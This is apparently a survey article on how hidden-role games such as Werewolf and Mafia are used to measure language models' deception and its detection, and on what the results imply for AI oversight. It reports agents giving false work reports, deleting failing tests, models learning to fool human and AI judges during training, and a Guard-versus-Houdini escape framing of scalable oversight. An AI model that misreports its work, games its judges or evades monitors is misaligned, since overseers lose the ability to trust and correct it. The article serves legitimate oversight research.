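# Testing whether AI can detect deception in social games, and what the results mean for AI oversight

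## Lying, hidden-role games and AI oversight

In a hidden-role game, or social deduction game, a minority of players who know each other's roles must hide among a majority who do not. Werewolf, Mafia and Among Us are the best-known examples. Since 2023, researchers have had large language models (programs such as ChatGPT that read and write text) play these games to measure how well the models deceive and notice deception. The results matter for AI oversight, the work of checking that an AI system behaves acceptably, because developers expect people and weaker models to check systems that may be able to mislead them.

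### Lying, deception and honest error

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of lying. The most widely accepted one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is that a person lies by making a statement to someone else, believing it false, and intending the other person to believe it. O'Gara (2023), in *Hoodwinked*, had language models play a murder mystery that supplies a clean case. A player named Lena killed another player in the hallway, and then told the survivors that she had been in the bathroom the whole time. (Whether a language model believes anything is a hard question. Here it is enough that the game had given the model a record of its own actions, and that its answer contradicted the record.)

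Whether someone is lying depends on what they believe, not on whether their statement is true. If George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and he believes it, he has made an honest mistake if there are none. In a short story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, but on the usual definition the prisoner still lied.

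Deception is broader than lying. It includes any statement, omission or action meant to cause a false belief, even if the statement is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. People can also deceive without words, as when someone packs a bag so that a thief will think the house will soon be empty.

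Many philosophers also hold that deception must succeed to count as deception, while research on language models tends to count attempts. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, define deception as a true or false statement or action aimed at misleading others and gaining an advantage. They also class hallucination, a model's confident invention of facts, as lying. This fits poorly with the traditional definition, because a false statement made in good faith is a mistake. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, sort deceptive statements by method. A player can leave out something relevant (omission), exaggerate or reframe something true (distortion), steer the talk elsewhere (misdirection) or make something up (fabrication). Fact-checking works well against fabrication but poorly against the other three methods.

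A werewolf who claims to be a villager is lying on the traditional definition, whether or not the lie is wrong. One might object that nobody really lies in a game, since everyone knows the rules permit it. The philosopher Thomas Carson says something similar about two cynical negotiators, each of whom knows that the other routinely misstates his final price. Neither vouches for the truth of what he says, so on Carson's definition neither lies. The werewolf's position is different because the other players know that somebody is lying but not who, and the werewolf badly wants them to believe his claim.

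### What an overseer sees

An overseer is the person or model that judges whether another model's conduct is acceptable. Suppose a company leaves an AI agent to repair software overnight. In the morning, the overseer has the agent's closing message, which says that every test passed, and a log of the commands the agent ran. With some systems, the overseer can also read the reasoning the model wrote before acting, often called a chain of thought or scratchpad. If some tests failed, the message is a lie. If all the remaining tests passed because the agent deleted the ones that failed, the message is true but deceptive. The log contains evidence of the deletion, but the overseer has to find it and understand it.

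That condition becomes harder to meet as systems do longer and more difficult work. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their judges.

Several agents may also mislead an overseer together. A coalition is a group of agents that coordinate towards a shared aim, openly or secretly. Collusion is the narrower case of secret coordination that harms others or defeats the agents' assigned task. For example, two agents form a coalition when they divide up a coding job so that one writes the code and the other reviews it. They are colluding if they secretly agree that the reviewer will report no problems.

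Hidden-role games contain most of the same material. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso point out that players in Among Us write thoughts on a scratchpad, speak in discussions and take actions. Agarwal and colleagues hide each player's scratchpad from the other players but log it for the researchers. A fellow player is therefore roughly in the position of an overseer who sees only a model's answers, while the researcher is closer to one who can read its reasoning.

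### A round of Werewolf

Dmitry Davidoff, a psychology student in Moscow, devised Mafia in the mid-1980s, and in 1997 the game designer Andrew Plotkin replaced the gangsters with werewolves. The rules vary. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-player version for a platform on which language models compete. Two players are werewolves, and each knows who the other is. The other six make up the village: a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary villagers, none of whom knows anyone else's role.

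Each night, in secret, the Doctor picks a player to protect, the Seer learns the role of one player they choose, and the werewolves vote on a victim. In the morning, a moderator announces who died, if anyone, and reveals that player's role.

The survivors then debate. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) tracked one of these debates by asking the models after every remark how they would vote. The Seer announced that a player called Derek was a werewolf. Some villagers believed her at once, while others began to suspect her. Derek responded by claiming a role he did not have and accusing someone else. This turned one undecided villager against him, but the Doctor kept suspecting the Seer until another player, Tyler, backed her and called Derek's behaviour suspicious.

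After the discussion, the players vote. In the *Game Arena* version, they vote publicly, one after another, and exile whoever gets the most votes. The moderator then reveals the exiled player's role. If there is a tie, no one is exiled. Another night follows. The village wins when it has exiled both werewolves, and the werewolves win when they equal the remaining villagers in number.

The werewolves' teamwork is also a small example of collusion. In another debate that Bailis and colleagues recorded, the players bid from 0 to 4 for the next turn to speak. The Seer had just exposed one of the werewolves. The exposed player and her partner both bid 4, and the partner had written in his private reasoning that he wanted to defend her. Nobody else bid more than 2.

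Who wins the game depends almost entirely on what the players say to each other. In a simple simulation by Bailis and colleagues, the village won 1.2% of 100,000 games played without communication. When the simulated Seer announced every werewolf she found and the villagers always believed her, the village won every game. Real play falls between these extremes because a werewolf can also claim to be the Seer.

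A model's record in Werewolf depends on the exact rules it plays under. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight roles in 500 games under each of several sets of rules. Under the standard rules, the village won 73.4% of the games. Its strategy was for the Seer to declare herself immediately and the Doctor to protect her every night, which left the werewolves little use for persuasion. Under rules that barred the Doctor from protecting the same player two nights in a row, let tied votes pass without a death, and rotated the order of speaking and voting, the village won 56.7%.

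Other games put the deception in different places:

- **Among Us** sends crewmates round a map to finish chores while impostors fake chores and kill, so that a player's movements are evidence as well as the player's words.
- **Avalon**, which Light, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *AvalonBench*, adapted for language models, eliminates nobody: players vote on who goes on each mission, any evil player on the team can sabotage it anonymously, and a good player called Merlin, who knows who is evil, must steer the others without giving himself away.
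- **Secret Hitler** has the players elect a government each round, whose two members choose a policy from cards that only they have seen, so that a secret fascist can always blame the draw.
- **Diplomacy** has no hidden roles at all, only seven European powers whose players negotiate in private and then reveal their written orders at the same moment, with nothing to hold anyone to a promise.

### Why researchers took up the games

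Examples of deception are hard to collect from ordinary life, because successful deceivers rarely admit it and words alone do not show what the speaker believed. Werewolf always has two players who can hardly win without deceiving the rest, and the game software records which two. The program behind *Game Arena* keeps an append-only log of every message, vote and use of a special power, and each entry lists the players allowed to see it. Researchers can then compare what a player knew with what the player said.

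Such a log provides role labels without extra work. A role label marks a speaker as belonging to the deceiving side, whatever the speaker says. A statement label, which marks a single statement as deceptive, takes more work and some argument, because a werewolf who says that nobody died last night may be right.

The earliest studies used human players. O'Gara cites work from 2015 and 2022 that applied language-processing software to deception in Mafia and similar discussions. Bailis and colleagues mention a 2022 dataset that includes logs of human play. In 2022, an AI system called Cicero reached human level at Diplomacy, bargaining with people in ordinary language.

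Language models began playing the hidden roles in 2023. In *Hoodwinked*, one player is a killer among innocents who are searching a locked house for the key, and each murder leads to a discussion and a vote. O'Gara ran the game with and without the discussion. When GPT-3 Curie, an early OpenAI model, played every part, the players banished the killer in 33% of games without discussion and in 55% with it. Discussion therefore helped the innocent players overall, but some who had seen the murder let the killer talk them out of what they knew. These witnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and 70% of the time after a discussion in which the killer took part.

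*AvalonBench*, from the same year, reported less flattering results for the models. Light and colleagues had ChatGPT play against simple rule-based programs. On the good side, ChatGPT won 22.2% of its games, while a rule-based program in the same seat won 38.2%. That program ignored everything the players said, and instead counted failed missions and ruled out teams that had to contain a saboteur. On the evil side, ChatGPT did slightly better than the program, winning 66.7% of its games compared with 61.8%.

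*Werewolf Arena* followed in 2024 and set models from Google and OpenAI against each other. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out ahead of GPT-4 in the ten-game final, partly because the other players found GPT-4's long, formal speeches suspicious. Ten games are far too few to establish much about either model. The Werewolf results in *Game Arena*, from 2026, rest on 31,472 games. By the end of 2024, *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* listed a good deal of work on Werewolf, along with studies of models playing Avalon, Among Us and Jubensha, a scripted murder-mystery game from China.

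### Four numbers

A win rate depends on the opposition, so researchers borrowed the Elo rating from chess. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso start every model at 1500 points and give it one rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate. Before a game, the chance that an impostor rated I will beat crewmates with an average rating of C is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − I)/400)).

If the impostor is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/1.1, or about 91%. After the game the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This impostor would therefore gain about 3 points for a win and lose about 29 for a loss.

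Elo suits chess better than Werewolf, because a Werewolf player can win by having a good partner or by drawing a role on the side that usually wins. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore estimate a separate contribution for each model in each role. Even then, the rating measures success at the whole game, and spotting liars is one part of that.

A detector that gives each statement a suspicion score needs a different measure, usually AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random deceptive statement above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two deceptive statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The deceptive statement scores higher in three of the four possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

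AUROC does not account for the base rate, which is the share of cases that are deceptive. At the start of a Werewolf game with two werewolves among eight players, the base rate is 25%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that a detector flags as deceptive. A detector that accuses one of the six honest players has a false-positive rate of about 17%. If it also accuses both werewolves, two of its three accusations are correct.

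Suppose the same detector is applied to 1,000 agents, two of which are deceptive. Its AUROC is unchanged and it still flags both deceptive agents, but it also flags about 166 honest ones.

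## Why an overseer must recognise deception, and a model of the contest

### Where overseers judge honesty

Developers judge a model's answers long before they release it. They commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes as the dominant way of aligning a model with human goals. People called annotators, whom some developers replace with another language model, rank several of the model's answers to the same request. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. If an annotator ranks a confident but false answer above a hesitant but true one, the model becomes more likely to give confident, false answers.

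Debate is a proposal for helping judges who know less than the model they are judging. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and the judge picks a winner. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that if the developer rewards the winner, training reinforces whatever the winner did. Proponents hope that a judge who could not find a flaw alone can recognise it once an opponent has pointed it out. The judge is in much the same position as a villager in Werewolf who hears two players accuse each other and must decide which to believe.

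Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in several experiments, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

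The evidence for debate is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it, on questions about scientific and technological discoveries. Weaker AI judges did not improve.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why debate helps some AI judges and not others. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings, mostly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong. The judges in those pairings also checked less once a critic had responded,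 and treated its objection as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a judge still has to test what the debaters say.

A dishonest debater may also make that testing very hard. Theorists worry about obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but too complicated for the judge to evaluate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) is part of a line of work that designs debate rules to prevent them. Even trained human judges anchor on irrelevant information and make errors in statistical reasoning, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes.

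After release, an overseer mostly reads what agents report about their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user had complained of missing database tables. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent looked again and found that its new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

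Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. They found that 162 of the reports (37%) made at least one claim that contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in a controlled experiment. The researchers asked agents to review sets of files, all small enough for the models to read in full, and counted a file as touched if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of those runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every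 file.

Neither study shows that the agents intended to mislead anyone, so some of these reports may be errors rather than lies. The overseer ends up with the same false belief either way.

### How rewarding approval can reward misleading the judge

A judge who misses a falsehood during training does more damage than one who misses it afterwards, because the training builds on the mistake. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple model of an AI judge's score:

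J = r + B + ε

Here r is the true quality of the answer, B is the effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random noise. The judge may be biased towards answers that are long, flattering, or include assurances that they are correct. Training raises J, but if true quality is hard to improve and the biases are easy to exploit, much of the rise may come from B.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a hurried annotator approves 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a model is right half the time. The annotator then approves 65% of its answers. If the model becomes right 60% of the time, approval rises to 70%. But if it stays at 50% and its wrong answers become convincing enough that the annotator approves 60% of them, approval rises to 75%. Here, becoming more persuasive raises approval more than becoming more accurate, although nobody wanted a persuasive model and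 the model need not intend anything.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in human judges. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

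After RLHF, the judges approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though the work was hardly more correct. In one version of the passage task, the judges accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. The trained models cherry-picked evidence from the passages or invented it. Their programs passed the simple tests that judges tend to write, but still contained errors and were harder to read.

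This became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but the evidence now looks weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they regard as major bugs in the code. During training on the passage task, the code cut the passages so short that the model usually could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all. Under these conditions, the model could do little except guess and argue well.

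When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim, though they repeated only the training and not the tests on people. The original team replied that human judges in a hurry do not read the whole passage either. That is true of many human judges, but it does not explain why the model should be unable to read the passage. The original experiment is better evidence about training with badly incomplete information than about RLHF in general.

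Later work has found the same pattern with AI judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when an AI judge accepted their answers as correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. With one 3-billion-parameter judge (parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the share of the smaller model's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached nearly 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

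Wang also trained the models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. The larger model's accuracy then rose by about 5 percentage points, which suggests that the AI judges had limited its improvement. The smaller model's accuracy did not collapse, but it showed no clear gain even with this reward, so the judges do not explain its failure to improve.

Ordinary mistakes fooled the judges. One problem asked how many pictures three children drew altogether. The model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge in the experiment accepted the answer.

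*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured language that can mislead without being false. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. In a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). By contrast, *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared six models before and after training on human preferences and found no significant difference in how often they faked their answers. With only six models, a modest effect could easily go undetected, but the result is a reason not to assume that such training increases every kind of dishonesty.

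The narrower claim, that training against a judge can exploit whatever falsehoods the judge accepts, seems well supported. Elasky and colleagues point out that rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, while accepting a bad one teaches the model that bad reasoning is acceptable.

### Could the overseer check the work instead?

One might object that none of this requires an overseer to recognise deception. If an agent says it has repaired a program, the overseer can run the program to check, and it hardly matters whether the agent's message was honest.

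This is good advice where such a check exists. Smyth and colleagues did not need to look for signs of lying, because the logs showed which files each agent had opened. *FormalJudge* (2026) goes further by using a language model only to extract simple facts from the record of an agent's work, and a logic program to work out what follows from them. Ordinary AI judges did worse as the agents grew larger and produced more convincing fake files and reasoning. With the logic program, a 7-billion-parameter judge could accurately assess 72-billion-parameter agents.

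But many checks take too much time and labour to apply to every answer in a training run. Wen and colleagues note that finding the correct answer usually takes several experts with no time limit. Developers therefore settle for quick ratings and for reward models that imitate them.

Other work has no outcome that a program can test. Elasky and colleagues give creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as examples. If an agent recommends one experiment over another, the overseer has to read the agent's reasons and decide whether they are the real ones and whether the agent has left anything out.

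The records may also be inconclusive. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. For 56 of these, the researchers could not say exactly what had been wrong because the records did not establish enough about the state of the work.

Even when an answer is correct, an overseer who plans to rely on the method again needs to know how the model reached it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) observes that a check on the final answer cannot distinguish a model that derived the answer from one that guessed and tested candidates until one fitted. Likewise, the agent in the earlier example that deleted its failing tests would pass a check that all remaining tests succeed.

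Scientific research combines several of these difficulties. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an evaluation in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. To check a table of numbers in the resulting paper, a reader may have to rerun the experiments, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

Finally, a model can learn to exploit an incomplete check. In their programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded models during training for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests available. The models learned to write programs that passed those tests but failed others.

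Checking and reading for deception therefore work best together, since suspicion can help an overseer choose which answers to check laboriously. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) studies a method in which an automatic lie detector flags suspicious answers during training and more trustworthy reviewers examine them. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, when the detector caught 99% of deceptive answers, undetected deception under this method fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. The trend held reliably only for detectors that caught at least 80%, and it was sensitive to changes in the kind of material the detector assessed.

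### Guards and Houdinis

If overseers have to recognise deception by models more capable than themselves, it would help to know how often they can succeed. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) treats oversight as a game in which a Guard tries to keep control and a Houdini tries to escape it.

They ran 14 language models against each other in both roles and used the results to give each model two Elo ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Under the usual Elo formula, a Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

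These ratings describe skill at one particular game. To predict how future models will do, Engels and colleagues needed to connect them with general ability. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. They then assumed that the connection has a simple shape. Below some general rating g₁, a model is too weak to play properly and its game rating stays flat. Between g₁ and a higher point g₂, the game rating rises in a straight line:

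game rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

Here E₁ is the game rating at the lower plateau, g is the model's general rating, and α is the slope. If α is 0.5, an extra 100 points of general rating adds 50 points to the game rating. Above g₂, the game rating is flat again because more general ability no longer helps in the game.

A small counting game shows why there should be an upper plateau. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who lands on 1, 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can bring the total up to the next number in the series. A model that has discovered this strategy cannot get any better at the game. Engels and colleagues had models write programs to play the game, and found roughly the expected shape, with some deviations among the weaker models.

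Their version of Mafia has five villagers and one mafioso. There is no Seer or Doctor, so the villagers must rely almost entirely on who has died, how people voted and what everyone says. Each day, the survivors speak once in each of three rounds, in random order, and then vote to eliminate someone. Each night, the mafioso kills a villager. The villagers win if they eliminate the mafioso, and the mafioso wins if only one villager is left. The villagers are the Guards and the mafioso is the Houdini.

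Across the models tested, ratings in both roles rose roughly linearly with general ability, but ratings as a villager rose faster than ratings as the mafioso. If this continued, villagers would do better and better against a mafioso of equal general ability.

That is encouraging, but it does not mean that weak villagers beat a strong mafioso. An overseer far behind in general ability still has to close the whole gap, and a steeper slope helps only to the extent that the overseer is capable. A villager who identifies the mafioso must also persuade the others, and may die that night.

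Engels and colleagues studied three other games. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the right side after two models argue. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, a fictional company's AI tries to escape while a monitor tries to contain it. The Houdini had the steeper slope in Backdoor Code. The wider evidence on whether deception or detection improves faster also conflicts.

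### Oversight in several steps

In nested scalable oversight, a weak overseer can oversee the strongest model indirectly, through a series of intermediate models. A trusted model oversees one that is somewhat stronger. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next one. This repeats up to the model that people want to control, and every step has to succeed.

Engels and colleagues derive a formula for the simple case in which both slopes are 1, so that each point of general ability adds one point in the game. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and let d be the gap between their ratings in the game. With n equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

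P(n) = [1 + 10^((d − D + D/n)/400)]^(−n).

For example, suppose the final Houdini is 800 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability (D = 800) but only 400 points ahead in the game (d = 400). Because the slope is 1, a Houdini with the same general ability as the first Guard would have a game rating 800 points below the final Houdini's, and so 400 points below the Guard's. At equal general ability, a Guard would therefore beat a Houdini 91% of the time.

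With one step, the first Guard faces the final Houdini directly. It is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With two steps, it first faces a Houdini that is only 400 points stronger in general ability. The head start cancels this gap, so the Guard wins half the time. The overseen model then becomes the Guard and faces the final Houdini, again on equal terms. Both Guards must win for oversight to succeed, so the chance of success is 25%.

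| Steps | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 79.9% | 32.6% |
| 6 | 82.3% | 31.0% |

The chance of success is highest with four steps and falls with each step added after that. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the Guard, but only up to a point, because the Guard loses about 9% of the time even against a Houdini of equal general ability. A long chain of tiny steps therefore has more chances to fail.

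Nested oversight can extend an advantage that overseers already have but can't create one, so its success depends mostly on the Guards' 400-point head start. Without it (D and d both 800), the best choice is a single step, which succeeds only about 1% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time across a general gap of 800 points, the Guards would need a head start of about 1,240 points, enough to beat Houdinis of equal general ability more than 99.9% of the time.

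Engels and colleagues then used the slopes they had measured in each game and chose the best number of steps. At a general gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, but only 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. All four success rates are poor by the standards of other dangerous technologies, and the estimates generally fall further as the gap grows.

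A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, so the estimate for debate is less than 2 percentage points above guessing. Although this estimate is far higher than the others, it does not show that debate is nearly four times as good a method of oversight as the discussion in Mafia.

### What the model takes for granted

The success rates come from extending straight lines a long way. The weakest of the 14 models had a general rating of 1103, and the strongest, a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, had 1377. The widest observable gap was therefore 274 points, so the estimates for a gap of 400 lie beyond the data. Engels and colleagues also assumed that neither line would flatten, although their theory predicts that both eventually will.

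Mafia shows how much this could matter. The mafioso's instructions allow for a night before anyone has spoken, which suggests that the game opens with a killing. That leaves four villagers and the mafioso. Suppose the villagers ignored the discussion entirely and agreed to eliminate someone by lot. They would catch the mafioso on the first day with a chance of 1 in 5. If they missed, another villager would die in the night, and on the second day they would have a chance of 1 in 3. Altogether, they would win

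1/5 + (4/5 × 1/3) = 7/15,

or about 47% of games. (If the game opened with a day instead, the figure would be 37.5%.)

Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win outside Debate. That does not seem right for Mafia, where villagers could do far better than the paper's estimate of 13.5% by drawing lots. A very persuasive mafioso might talk the villagers into doing worse than chance, as the killers in *Hoodwinked* talked some witnesses out of what they had seen, but villagers who knew they were so badly outmatched could stop listening. It seems at least as likely that the line for weak villagers should have flattened out before 13.5%.

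The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, so success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. In the four-step example, each step succeeds 76% of the time, which gives an overall success rate of 33% if the steps are independent. The overall rate would be 76% if the steps always succeeded or failed together, and about 4% if no two steps ever failed together. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other in ways that compound or reduce errors.

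Failures may compound in a real chain of oversight because the second Guard is a model that the first Guard helped to train. But in Engels and colleagues' experiments, the Guards were finished models that different companies had trained separately. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examined what a model picks up from an AI judge during training. When judges doubted a certain kind of correct answer, the trained model learned to refuse to give such answers, even when it knew them. Using a jury of several judges did not remove the problem. The study looked at refusals rather than lies, but if a model can inherit its judge's mistaken doubts, it might also inherit its judge's mistaken trust. The same deception could then work at every step, and the winning chances in the table would be too high for such Guards.

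Another assumption is that success depends on the gap in strength between the players. When both slopes equal 1, only this gap matters, so a weak Guard facing a slightly stronger Houdini has the same chance as a strong Guard facing a Houdini that is stronger by the same margin.

Wang's experiments on school mathematics cast some doubt on this. Wang compared a 3-billion-parameter judge overseeing the smaller model with a 7-billion-parameter judge overseeing the larger one. The 3-billion-parameter judge had the greater lead over the model it was judging, yet it was fooled 2.6 to 3.5 times sooner during training, depending on the threshold. The judge's own skill may therefore matter as well as its lead, but Wang tested only 12 combinations of judge and model, too few to separate the effects of skill and lead statistically. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the models they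 judged, so oversight of a much stronger model could work differently.

Chatbot Arena ratings are also a slightly awkward measure of general ability, because they come from people voting for the answers they prefer. If voters sometimes prefer persuasive answers to correct ones, a model's rating partly measures how well it pleases judges. Engels and colleagues similarly suggest that some odd results in their counting game may reflect models' appeal to human preferences more than their intelligence.

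The mafioso in these games deceives because it is instructed to, and the villagers are warned in their instructions that their opponents are very good at deceiving people. The results therefore measure capability, or what models can do when they try, against an audience that expects deception, rather than propensity, or what models tend to do unprompted. Engels and colleagues say that training models to deceive would have been more realistic, but many of the models belonged to companies that did not allow outsiders to retrain them in this way.

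Success at detecting instructed or deliberately trained deception may not carry over to other kinds. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe had reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a trigger. It did no better than chance on the faulty programs that resulted from Wen and colleagues' own approval training. The drop is large, though the doubts about their training set-up apply here too.

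Lastly, the Guard in Mafia is a group. Five villagers hear the same conversation, compare suspicions and vote, while an annotator or monitoring model usually decides alone. A group can correct individual mistakes if its members make different ones. If five judges are each right about a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. In these games, however, the villagers were all copies of one model, and copies are likely to share their errors. If all five always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 60% of the time.

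The group also has weaknesses that a single overseer reading an agent's report lacks. The mafioso can vote, turn the villagers against each other, and kill the most perceptive of them overnight. But the villagers know from the beginning that exactly one player is against them, while the overseer does not know whether there is any deception to find. A villager's rating could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well the same model would perform as a lone overseer. Engels and colleagues did not test how the results change with the number of villagers.

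## How a game supplies statements known to be deceptive

Engels and colleagues' Mafia results show which side won, but not which lies the villagers noticed. To measure that, researchers need statements already known to be honest or deceptive. They can then show each statement to a person or a model, ask whether it is deceptive, and count the correct answers.

Researchers have used four kinds of evidence to decide whether a remark was deceptive: the speaker's role, the speaker's own report, whether the remark matched what the speaker privately knew, and whether it matched the game's log. Each kind requires different records, and they often lead to different conclusions about the same remark.

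### The speaker's role

The easiest method uses role labels, which require only a list of the players' roles. It counts everything a werewolf says as deceptive and everything other players say as honest.

In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) used players' roles to sort 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 language models. Each game had 12 players. The wolves' side had three ordinary wolves and a wolf king, who can shoot another player when he dies. The good side had four ordinary villagers and four players with special powers, including a seer.

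However, a player's role also affects what they talk about. A seer, unlike an ordinary villager, has inspections to report. Cui and colleagues call this the role-topic confound. They trained a simple classifier that told the wolves' side from the good side with 85.7% accuracy. But a classifier of the same kind told good players with special powers from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, though neither group contained a wolf. A detector can therefore do well on role labels just by recognising the speaker's role in the game.

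To reduce the problem, the researchers compared only the ordinary wolves (1,394 statements) with the ordinary villagers (1,791). They counted words in 12 categories, adjusting for the length of each statement and the model that produced it. The wolves used more words expressing certainty than the villagers did, but also more expressing uncertainty, and they used fewer aggressive words.

The clearest difference was in words that intensify emotion. The wolves scored 0.139 higher, on a scale that roughly counts matching words per 100. Almost all of the difference came from one word, *tai*, which means "too". Removing *tai* from the list of 13 intensifiers cut the difference to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. Removing any other word barely changed it.

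*Tai* is a poor sign of emotion. In one game, a wolf used it to object that two matching inspection reports were too much of a coincidence, an argument about evidence that a villager might well have made. Three people also rated the emotion in 392 of the statements, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the word count (0.157).

The human raters did notice other differences. Wolves explained their innocence at greater length, tried harder to appear trustworthy, and talked more about themselves. The raters also found them more emotional, regardless of what the word count measured. So being a wolf does affect how a player speaks. But wolves also know who their teammates are and want a different result from the vote, and either of these could affect their speech without any particular statement being a lie.

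Cui and colleagues also asked five language models to identify a speaker's side from a single statement, after showing them two labelled examples from each side. Half of the 480 test statements came from wolves, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The models were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time.

It is hard to know how good that is. If a wolf correctly recalls how someone voted yesterday, the statement contains no lie, but a judge who calls it honest is still marked wrong. The researchers did not check whether any of the statements were true, and they say their results concern the language of roles rather than lying.

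Role labels also misclassify some statements by players on the good team. A seer who has found a wolf may pretend to be an ordinary villager for a day, because the wolves would otherwise kill her that night. This is a lie by the usual definition, but the role label marks it as honest.

### The speaker's own report

Researchers can instead ask the speaker to label its own statements. In Agarwal and colleagues' version of Werewolf, each model privately recorded, after every public statement it made, whether the statement was deceptive. It also gave its confidence, a reason, and any method of deception used (omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication).

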